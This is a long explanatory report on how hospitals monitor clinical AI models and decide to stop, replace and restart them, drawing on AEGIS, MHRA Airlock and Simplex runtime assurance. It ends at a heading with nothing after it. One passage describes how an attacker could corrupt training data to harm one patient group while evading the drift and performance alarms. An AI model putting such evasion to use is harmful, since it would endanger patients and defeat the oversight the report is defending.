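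The probability that an alarm is real depends partly on how common faults are. If faults are rare, a test that gives false alarms for at most 5% of sound models may still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose hospitals monitor 1,000 models for a year and 100 become faulty. If the test detects 80 of those and gives false alarms for 45 of the 900 sound models, 64% of alarms are real, which is well above the 25% threshold. If only 20 models become faulty, the same test gives 16 real alarms and 49 false ones. About 25% of alarms are then real, which is so near the threshold that the decision is very close.

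If a small hospital accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm and 20 models in 1,000 are faulty, only about 8% of its alarms will be real, so it should investigate an alarm without stopping the model. A hospital can only estimate p, but the calculation still shows which assumptions would change the decision. It leaves out the model's false alerts, which a hospital could include by deciding how many are as bad as one missed deterioration.

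### AEGIS, a set of rules written as software

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden set explicit rules for such decisions when a manufacturer keeps retraining its model on new data. In each round, the software evaluates the newly trained candidate separately from the model already in use.

The candidate takes a test on a fixed set of patients whose data never enter training. For a sepsis model, Afdideh and colleagues checked the results in this order:

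1. **Reject** the candidate if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Give **conditional approval**, which means closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or how the model reaches its results.
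4. **Approve** it otherwise.

The software tests the released model on the newest batch of patients. A separate alarm sounds if the model's sensitivity is below 0.65, if it is more than two or three percentage points below its result on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

If a candidate replacement passes while the alarm is sounding for the model in use, the hospital has a reason to switch quickly. The most serious case is an alarm when the candidate has been rejected, because the model in use may be unsafe and the new one can't replace it. The hospital then needs a fallback that isn't another version of the same model.

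The researchers ran 11 rounds on stored intensive care records, with 4,067 patients in the fixed test set.

| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Share of inputs that shifted | Decision on the candidate | Alarm on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training data | 0.723 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0% | Approve | No |
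| 6 | Half of the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Patients from the original hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Patients from the original hospital | 0.824 | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and diagnoses | 0.428 | 100% | Reject | Yes |

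In round 10, the software rejected the candidate because its sensitivity was 0.428, far below the 0.65 floor. The candidate's AUROC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 at the start, so a rule based on AUROC could easily have let it through. A rule with only the 0.65 floor would have caught this failure but would not have intervened in any earlier round.

The decision in round 8 is harder to defend. The software approved a candidate even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below that of the first approved version, a larger drop than the rules allow. Its sensitivity was also lower than that of the candidate sent for clinical review in round 7. The paper attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" in the full system and acknowledges that simpler rules would have sent the candidate for review. A hospital that adopted a system like this would need to know exactly when the software may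 set aside a safety check.

The rules also left the corrupted records in the training data. In the simulation, every batch joined the training set regardless of the decision about the model, and the 25,000 corrupted records more than doubled the set's size. Round 10 shows why the full design calls for quality checks and expert review before new data enter training.

This was not a live trial. The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules would catch real failures. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which would not be available in time for an early warning. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, notes that AEGIS only supports decisions, which remain with manufacturers and the usual regulatory procedures.

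The researchers tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals, using 100 batches from each. At the 30% threshold, the score raised no false alarms. It detected none of the batches from the second hospital when they held 100 patients, 11% when they held 200, and all of them at 500. The score never reached the 90% needed to trigger the alarm on the released model, so a real move to a different hospital would not have set off that alarm through drift alone.

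AEGIS also has no non-AI baseline. Its fixed reference is the first approved version of the model. A hospital could add a comparison with a points score, but that would need its own margin and rule for what to do when the model fails.

### When a detectable change is too small to matter

The Karolinska team also tried AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on scans. They scored how closely its outlines matched those of experts, from 0 to 1. In this version, an alarm sounded whenever the average score on a new batch was lower than on the previous one. A fall from 0.748 to 0.745 was enough. Scores varied so much between patients that, with about 200 scans in a batch, chance alone could easily produce a difference ten times as large.

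Testing for statistical significance would prevent alarms like that one, but it doesn't show whether a change matters to patients. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, reached the same conclusion in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which draws on seven products from a programme that studies such problems with manufacturers.

Whether a fall in sensitivity is statistically significant depends largely on the number of patients. If a large group of hospitals compared two periods with 10,000 deteriorations each, a fall from 60% to 58% would be significant, but the hospitals might accept it in return for fewer false alerts. On the invented wards, with 50 deteriorations a month, a fall from 60% to 44% would not be significant. But the model would have found 22 patients instead of 30, and doctors would want to look into that without waiting for another month of data.

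The Airlock products show how hard it is to set a threshold. Octopath, which examines tissue slides for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, which varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. Eye2Gene, which helps identify rare inherited eye diseases, has few patients to learn from, and genetic tests often don't settle whether it was right. For DeepX AI's skin cancer tool, the worry was that a good overall result could hide poor performance on some skin tones.

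The experts who advised the programme suggested judging errors by their severity as well as their frequency, and considering how often clinicians make the same errors. Some wanted transcription software to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. If a stop threshold ignores human error, software could be removed even though it makes fewer errors than the people who would replace it.

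The MHRA suggests that manufacturers specify what levels of which measures would allow, pause or end a planned update. For example, an update to an NHS tool that summarises patient records can't go ahead until it passes checks for invented facts and missing information. But the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* explains that the work on this tool used synthetic data, so it doesn't show how well the rule would protect patients. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants could not settle which thresholds should trigger a new regulatory assessment, but thought that a manufacturer should not get advance approval for a change that nobody can adequately monitor.

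### How safety boards stop clinical trials

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who review the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Statistical limits, such as those of a group sequential design, guide the committee's judgement but don't replace it.

Judgement is useful because a single result can mislead. A treatment might reduce heart attacks enough to cross a limit while causing more strokes, or the apparent reduction might come from a data error at one hospital. A committee can weigh these possibilities. It can also recommend stopping before the results cross any limit if several patients die in an unexpected way.

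A hospital could give a similar role to a few people who have no stake in the model's success, such as a statistician and a doctor from another department. They would review slow declines and harm in subgroups, and see the comparison with NEWS alongside treatment rates and deaths. They would often have weaker evidence than a trial committee, because most hospitals don't randomly assign patients to be treated with or without the model.

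A committee that meets every few months is also too slow to deal with a broken laboratory feed. Afdideh and colleagues suggest combining automated rules with committee oversight of the kind used at Duke Health in North Carolina. Software would handle routine checks, and the committee would make the broader decisions.

### Should software be able to stop the model by itself?

The main argument for an automatic stop is speed. If a committee meets once a month, a decision about a fault will take about two weeks on average. If the fault causes three extra missed deteriorations a week, about six will occur during that delay. Financial firms use automatic kill switches for trading programs for the same reason, although their losses can build up in seconds.

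An automatic rule is also harder to influence after an alarm. A manufacturer may lose money and customers if its product is switched off, and hospital managers who paid for the model may be reluctant to admit that it has failed. Either can find reasons to wait for another month of data. But commercial interests can still affect the rule, because someone has to choose the thresholds. In Vara's case, the same company supplies the software and the system that monitors it.

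The main argument against automatic stops is that false ones take a useful model away from patients. Suppose an automatic rule causes four false stops a year, each lasting a week, and the model prevents one missed deterioration a week. The false stops then cause four missed deteriorations a year. If there is one real fault a year, the rule still prevents more misses than it causes, because it avoids the six that would result from waiting for the committee. If there is only one fault every two years, the rule avoids an average of three misses a year and causes four.

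Much of this advantage depends on how slowly people decide. If someone on call can make the decision within a day, the delay adds less than half a missed deterioration per fault, and the automatic rule is worse in both cases. For slow declines, a hospital may therefore gain more from having a person on call than from automating the stop.

Anyone who knows the stopping rule and can tamper with the data could also trigger an automatic stop on purpose, disabling a model that hospitals depend on. In round 10 of the AEGIS simulation, corrupted records set off the alarm on the released model although nobody had changed the model. An attacker could instead try to avoid the alarm by corrupting the training data in a way that harms one group of patients but leaves overall performance intact. Afdideh and colleagues propose looking for such attacks by running older versions of the model in the background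 and checking whether they suddenly disagree with the current one. They suggest that disagreement without reports of harm may call for closer monitoring rather than an immediate return to an older version.

An automatic stop is easiest to justify when the fault is unmistakable and the fallback is ready. For other alarms, a hospital could switch the model off after 24 hours unless a named person decides to keep it on and records the reason. Nobody could then keep a doubtful model running by postponing the decision, and a doctor who could see that the alarm was false would have time to prevent the stop.

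### Who has the authority to stop it?

Marcus Schabacker, who leads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, wants hospitals to decide who can stop an AI tool, and when, before the tool is introduced. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) quotes him asking, "Who has the authority?" The article recommends a protocol that specifies who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides that it is safe to use again. It also recommends drills to test the protocol.

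A clinician can immediately disregard the model's output for one patient. But clinicians see only their own patients, so they may not notice a pattern. They also tend to check less as they come to trust a tool, so the more reliable it is, the less likely they are to catch its remaining errors. The Airlock programme raised this concern about TORTUS, which writes notes from consultations and achieved a precision of 98.9% in real use. Similarly, Schabacker argues that requiring a doctor to look at each X-ray doesn't show how often a quick glance catches a serious mistake.

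A ward should be able to suspend a model locally for a short time. The head of the ward can see when alerts have become unmanageable and is often available at night, when a committee is not. At Michigan, nurses' reports led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts. However, a ward has too few patients to judge whether a model is gradually losing accuracy.

The hospital is better placed to decide on longer suspensions and withdrawal because it has data from every ward and can compare the model with NEWS. It can also cut off access for everyone. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a US healthcare organisation that blocked a decision-support tool after finding that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records. That decision was about privacy, but a hospital could also block a model that had become inaccurate.

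The manufacturer may be the first to learn that an update has failed at several hospitals, and it may be able to disable the model at all of them at once. But it has a commercial reason to hesitate, and it doesn't know whether each hospital's fallback is ready. If it switched the model off without warning, nurses could wrongly take the lack of alerts to mean that their patients were stable.

Stopping a model should be easier than restarting it. In the earlier example, suspending a sound model for a week leads to one missed deterioration, while running a faulty one for a week leads to three, so a hospital can let many people order a short suspension. Restarting should require more evidence, and fewer people should be able to approve it. Yousef and colleagues want named clinical and technical owners to approve the original launch, and the same two people could approve a return to use.

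Whoever has the authority to stop the system also needs a way to do it. A hospital's contract should let it turn off the model without the manufacturer's permission, and the staff on duty need to know how. If only the manufacturer's technicians can disable the alerts, a ward manager who wants to stop them at night has to wait until they reach one.

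## What happens after the model is switched off?

When a hospital switches off a deterioration model, nurses need another way to find the patients who are getting worse. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that hospitals plan a substitute workflow before launch, so that taking a tool offline doesn't disrupt care. Researchers have hardly studied what happens on a ward after such a stop. Most of the evidence comes from similar events, such as failures of whole record systems, so the timetable that follows is an untested worked example.

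### The first day

Suppose the laboratory feed failed overnight, and the person with authority to stop the model switches it off at 10:00. Within minutes, every ward needs a message that gives the time when the scores became unreliable, tells staff to use NEWS, and warns them that the absence of an alert no longer means anything. The nurse in charge of each ward confirms receipt, because people easily miss a notice on a screen.

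Technicians then take the old scores off every display. A low score from 09:00 that is still visible at 15:00 could reassure a doctor about a patient who has since become much sicker. A blank space or a zero could also mislead, so the screen should show "score unavailable". The technicians store the old scores for the investigation.

By about 10:30, NEWS alerts should be reaching the nurses. Software has been calculating NEWS in the background, so the hospital mainly has to display it. Nurses must also take new measurements from any patient whose last set is old. They should start with patients whose NEWS is already above the threshold but who had no alert from the model, because staff may not have responded to them yet. Patients with a recent model alert but a low NEWS would not appear on the NEWS alert list. Some of those model alerts may have been right, so a doctor should see these patients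 before anyone closes the alert.

By midday, the hospital has to decide whether the wards need more staff. On the invented wards, NEWS gives 150 alerts a month instead of 100, or fewer than two extra a day. But at the rates in the Yale comparison of NEWS with eCARTv5, a hospital with 3,000 stays a month would have about 11 more patients with alerts each day. If each response took 15 minutes, nurses would need almost three extra hours a day.

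In the afternoon, technicians look for other software that used the model's scores. A bed-management program might use them to suggest who can leave intensive care, and it might treat a missing score as a low one. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation. This inventory would be more useful during a stop if it also listed the programs that receive each tool's output. Inventories can miss some tools, however. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the oversight committee at University of Wisconsin Health and acknowledges that the committee may not know about AI embedded in larger products.

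The night staff were not there at 10:00, so the day staff have to repeat the message at handover. By the next morning, someone should have counted how many NEWS alerts staff responded to and how quickly.

### Choosing the fallback

NEWS is the obvious fallback on a ward. It doesn't use blood tests, so it still works if the laboratory feed breaks, and nurses can add up the points by hand if the computers fail. But a fault in the electronic vital signs would affect both NEWS and the model until nurses took the readings themselves.

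Going back to an earlier version of the model lets staff keep the same screens and routines, and it can work well if an update caused the fault. But both versions read the same laboratory feed, so a fault in the feed could affect both. If developers trained both versions before a change in treatment, both may also be wrong about patients treated since. The old version may no longer outperform simpler methods, as happened with eCARTv2 in one health system by 2023. The hospital can test the old version on stored data from the past few weeks. If it makes the same errors, the update was probably not the cause and going back would not help. If the hospital does go back, it must also restore the old alert threshold, because the same score can mean different things in different versions.

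Some services can't return to their old capacity immediately. Suppose a screening centre takes 200 mammograms a day, of which software reports 100, and the centre's radiologists can read at most 130. If the software is switched off, 70 mammograms a day go unread. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on hospital computer failures, puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days. A stop of 24 working days would leave 1,680 mammograms waiting. The centre could temporarily invite fewer women and read the most urgent images first, but this delays some diagnoses. On a ward, a reduced service might mean using the model only where its data are still reliable.

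Sometimes a model needs no replacement. University of Wisconsin Health used one to predict busy days in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and no longer needed the call-in shift or the model. Liao and colleagues report ten deployments and two retirements of working models that were no longer needed. They distinguish retirement from removal for errors, so their experience doesn't show how a hospital copes when a model it still depends on fails.

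### Can people still do the work?

The best-known evidence that staff may lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

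Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. In a trial, the software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

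Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more hurried. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and those rates may have been high partly by chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, per colonoscopy as before.

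A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion*, found that only this study gave direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. Two other colonoscopy studies found no such loss.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not a significant change from the start after adjustment for differences between patients. These results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval is compatible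 with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A temporary loss would still matter to a hospital planning for a sudden stop, because the first days resemble the Polish situation more closely, and an average over several months could hide a bad first week.

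The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) challenges the Polish result more directly, because its doctors also kept using AI for some patients. One centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients seen from 2021 to 2023, detection in the rooms without it did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask a loss caused by AI.

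Skill loss is therefore plausible but not established. If it is real, it also distorts the comparison between a model and human practice, because doctors working without the model perform worse than they did before it was introduced. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it over the same months, so AI seemed to help even though both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason, which is another reason to measure human practice before launch.

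Staff who joined after launch may never have learned the old method. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, to distinguish it from deskilling, which is the loss of an ability someone already had. A nurse may know how to add up a NEWS score but have never used one to decide whom to call. An editorial described in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, similarly warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is switched off.

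### What computer outages show about continuity plans

When a hospital's record system fails, staff may lose access to notes, prescriptions and test results all at once. Stopping one model causes a much smaller disruption, but one that is easier to overlook.

A ward's own plan can keep care going when a computer system fails, but the ward may need the whole hospital's help to find the fault. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe an eight-hour computer failure in a large London intensive care unit. The unit had prepared an offline copy of its charts, which staff could open on networked computers or print from designated backup machines. Staff moved to paper and kept the service running. However, it took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault, because the network had failed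 only in places and the hospital had no overall plan.

Backup plans can fail because staff don't follow them. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down* summarises a study of 80,381 safety reports, 76 of which described problems while a record system was down. In 46% of the 76, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. Nearly half of the 76 involved laboratory orders or results. These figures can't show how often plans fail overall, because staff would rarely report an outage they handled well.

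Even when care continues, staff have to work harder. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that workload rose substantially but the effects on crowding were mixed. It identifies preparation as the most likely key to coping.

The largest recent example began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The affected services included 239 directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48 hours, partly because technicians had to repair each computer by hand.

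Tully and colleagues measured the outage by checking which hospital systems responded over the internet, so they could not see how well staff coped or whether patients came to harm. The outage still matters when choosing a fallback. If software calculates NEWS on the same computers as the model, one faulty update can disable both, so wards need paper charts as well. A supplier's fault can also affect many hospitals on the same day, so it is risky to rely on borrowing staff from a neighbouring hospital.

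### Finding the affected patients

The hospital has to preserve the evidence on the first day. For each patient, it should save the model's version and threshold, the inputs as they were at the time, the score, and any alert and response. The finished record is not enough, because staff correct and backdate entries. Technicians should also suspend automatic deletion, such as the deletion after 30 days in the earlier study of chest X-ray software.

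The fault usually began before the alarm, sometimes months before. On a CUSUM chart, the last time the running total was at zero is a rough estimate of the starting date. Investigators can look for a software update, new equipment or a change in treatment around that date. If they can only narrow the start to between March 1 and March 20, the patient review should begin with March 1.

Suppose 2,000 patients passed through the wards while the fault lasted. Technicians can correct the stored inputs and run the model again to find patients it should have flagged. If there are 60, and 15 of them deteriorated, clinicians read those 15 patients' records first and judge whether an earlier alert would have changed their care. They should also read a random sample of the other patients' records, because even a sound model misses people. The review should also include patients who may have had unnecessary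 treatment after a false alert.

How urgently a hospital should review the model's past cases depends on whether it can still prevent harm. Most patients who deteriorated on a ward have already had treatment. But if the software missed a tumour on an X-ray, the patient may be at home and getting worse. The hospital should immediately start re-reading the X-rays that the software classified as normal, without waiting to learn what caused the fault.

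Anyone who needs another test or treatment should hear from the hospital straight away. Patients whom the fault probably harmed should also get an explanation, even if nothing more can be done for them. Joyce and colleagues note that clinical AI tools are often invisible to patients, so the hospital may first have to explain that it was using one. It is harder to decide whether to tell all 2,000. A general notice would be more open but worry many people whose care was unaffected.

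Joyce and colleagues describe how staff at Duke Health report problems through the ordinary safety reporting system, which has a flag for AI. A clinical reviewer and a member of the AI oversight team then work with the people responsible for the model to find the cause. The reviewer records how serious the event was, even if nobody was harmed, and what will reduce the risk. The hospital should also tell the manufacturer, because other hospitals may be using the same version. According to Health Data Management, ECRI has expanded its device problem reporting network to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

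### Why retraining is not always the remedy

A good first test is to rerun the stored inputs through the approved version of the model. If the scores differ from those nurses saw, something in the software or its settings changed. If they match, the cause is more likely to be in the inputs, the patients or their treatment.

Suppose the laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 1.0 becomes 88, and the model treats healthy patients as if their kidneys had failed. Converting the units fixes the problem. If the hospital retrained the model on the mixed data instead, the new model would learn a false link between creatinine and risk, and it could fail again when someone corrected the units.

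Retraining can also do harm when the model's success caused the monitoring alarm, because the new model would learn from outcomes that treatment had changed. If nurses ignored the alerts because there were too many, the hospital may need a different threshold or more staff.

Retraining makes more sense when the relation between patients' measurements and their outcomes has really changed, but it needs enough new cases. With 50 deteriorations a month, the invented wards would have only 100 after two months. That may be enough to rescale the probabilities, but it is very few for retraining a model that uses 97 inputs.

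### Testing the repair and restarting

A repaired model goes back into shadow mode before nurses see its alerts. Yousef and colleagues explain that this kind of silent test can show whether a model is accurate on incoming cases, runs reliably and quickly, and works with the hospital's data. The test can't establish whether people will make better decisions with the model.

In shadow mode, nurses respond to NEWS and prevent some of the deterioration it flags, so the comparison favours the model, as it did before the first launch. Suppose that, among patients who would deteriorate without a response, NEWS flags 50 that the model misses, and the model flags 20 that NEWS misses. If responding to NEWS prevents deterioration in 60% of the 50, 20 patients in each group will deteriorate, and the model will look as good as NEWS although it found far fewer patients. A rule that let the model return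 as soon as it matched NEWS in this comparison would therefore be unsafe. The hospital has to correct for the effect of treatment or require the model to appear much better than NEWS.

The amount of evidence should also depend on the repair. A full comparison could take nine months or more on the invented wards, which is far too long to wait after technicians have reconnected a cable. One reasonable set of criteria would be:

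| Repair | Evidence required before restart |
|---|---|
| Restored data feed or corrected units, same model | Old test cases give the same scores as before the fault, and live inputs stay complete and plausible for a week |
| Rescaled probabilities | Predicted risks match outcomes in patients whose data were not used for the rescaling, and nurses can handle the number of alerts |
| Retrained model or new version | The same comparison with NEWS that a new model would need before launch |

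The hospital should write down the criteria for restarting the model before it first stops the model, or at least before it sees the test results. Otherwise, staff who want the model back may accept whatever result it achieves. Restarting on one ward limits the harm if the repair was incomplete. Staff there need to know that the scores are back and whether the threshold has changed. The monitoring test should begin again with new data.

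If the model doesn't meet the criteria by an agreed date, the hospital should withdraw it. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, recommends that withdrawal include moving the data, recording the lessons and informing the people affected.

### Drills and periods without AI

The simplest drill uses invented patients. Nurses calculate NEWS by hand and decide whom to call, while technicians practise removing the model's scores from a test system. Nobody's care depends on the result, but the drill doesn't test how staff would cope on a busy afternoon.

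In a more realistic drill, the hospital hides the model from one ward for a shift. To protect patients, a nurse elsewhere can watch the model's alerts and phone the ward if staff there haven't responded to someone who may be seriously ill. This takes up at least one nurse's shift. The hospital can measure how long the ward took to change to NEWS, how many alerts nurses answered and whether an old score was still visible anywhere.

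*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff used backup programs to look up records and issue 22 prescriptions, which took less than 19 minutes on average to complete. But the hospital had warned everyone in advance and scheduled the shutdown for 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, so the drill was easy and tested the equipment more than the staff.

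Some organisations want clinicians to work regularly without AI to keep their skills. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. If the AI is useful, patients seen during these periods lose its benefit. Calafiore reports on a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was introduced and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The difference between those changes is 4.9 percentage points.

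Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a month and its doctors practise without AI on one day in 20. If AI adds 4.9 percentage points to the detection rate, the practice days will mean that doctors find adenomas in about 29 fewer patients a year. If detection at a clinic without practice days would fall by six points, as in Poland, a month-long stop would mean missing adenomas in 60 patients. Even if the practice days prevented that whole loss, they would be worthwhile only if such a stop happened at least once every two years or so.

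It isn't clear that scheduling days without AI would keep staff from losing their skills. A group of Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, working without it on some days was not enough to preserve their skill. Until there is better evidence, hospitals have more reason to use simulated cases and short drills, and to keep measuring how well staff do without the model.

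## How do other critical fields keep a simpler system ready?

A hospital that switches off its deterioration model goes back to a method its nurses may not have relied on for months. Aircraft designers, weather services, trading firms and industrial plants also use complex systems they don't fully trust. Some keep a second system running all the time, while others only make sure they can stop.

### A simple controller behind an advanced one

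In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that engineers now call the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A monitor watches the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the advanced one.

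Sha illustrated the principle with software that sorts a list. A fast program, which may contain errors, sorts the list first. A short program then checks that the items are in order and that none is missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. The result is right however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A ward has no such check, because nobody can confirm at noon that a patient the model did not flag will still be well at midnight.

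Sha also argued that a system's reliability depends less on how varied its parts are than on having one simple, reliable core (*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*). By that reasoning, the five extra models that check a brain-scan product at Stanford can't replace a verified fallback, however different their designs.

Simplex is still a starting point for machines with learned parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for protection while the machine is running, because tests and proofs before launch can't guarantee that a machine will meet only the situations its designers expected.

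### Calculating when to switch

Suppose a driverless shuttle is heading for a barrier at 10 m/s. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the shuttle by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance from speed v at braking rate b is v²/(2b), which is 10 metres here.

If the monitor waited until the barrier was exactly 10 metres away, it could be too late. It checks ten times a second, and between two checks the advanced controller might do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate. If the shuttle can gain at most 2 m/s every second, it could cover 1.01 metres before the next check and reach 10.2 m/s. It would then need another 10.4 metres to stop. With a time T between checks and a maximum acceleration a, the monitor can leave the advanced controller in charge only if the distance d to the barrier satisfies

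d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

The right-hand side comes to 11.4 metres. At the first check where the barrier is closer than that, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

| Speed | Time between checks | Braking | Switch when the barrier is closer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 11.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 3.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 25.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.1 s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 21.8 m |

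Slow checks more than double the distance, so the advanced controller hands over control much earlier than it needs to. A wet road is more dangerous than slow checks because the monitor may not detect it. A shuttle that began braking 11.4 metres from the barrier, as if the road were dry, would hit it at about 6.6 m/s. The proof of safety therefore depends on how accurately the engineers have modelled the brakes and the road.

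The formula doesn't include the advanced controller's past record, so a controller that has driven perfectly for a year gives up control at 11.4 metres, just as a new one would. The statistical tests that suit hospitals, by contrast, need dozens of cases, and with a simple e-process a good record delays the alarm. A hospital can't replace these tests with a rule like the shuttle's, because it has no equation for the last moment at which a nurse using NEWS could still rescue a patient.

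Simplex can prevent a crash without showing whether the advanced controller is any better than the simple one. An operator would still have to compare the two statistically over many journeys.

### Evidence from aircraft

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-established example in live use, Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground and doesn't involve AI. The unverified controller can be a human pilot, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The US Air Force has flown the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

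Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In some of them, the AI fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the AI but little evidence about the fallback, which nobody had to use in those fights. The fallback also relied on a highly trained person with hands near the controls, and few wards could provide that.

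Engineers sometimes want a backup that is too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup's plan during operation. In the shuttle's case, software would calculate whether the shuttle could still stop after obeying each new command. If not, the shuttle would follow the last stopping plan that had passed the check. The researchers proved that the method is safe and tested it on simulated groups of F-16s, where neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands but no aircraft collided. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

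The original design also left the simple controller in charge once it had taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that lets the learned controller take over again and retrains it while the simple one is running. The return can be quick because the monitor only has to establish that the machine is in a safe position. A hospital, by contrast, has to collect new cases before restarting a repaired model.

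The main aviation standard for this approach is F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to use monitors and backups to keep a complex function within safe limits when designers can't verify it by the usual methods.

### Two forecasts of the same weather

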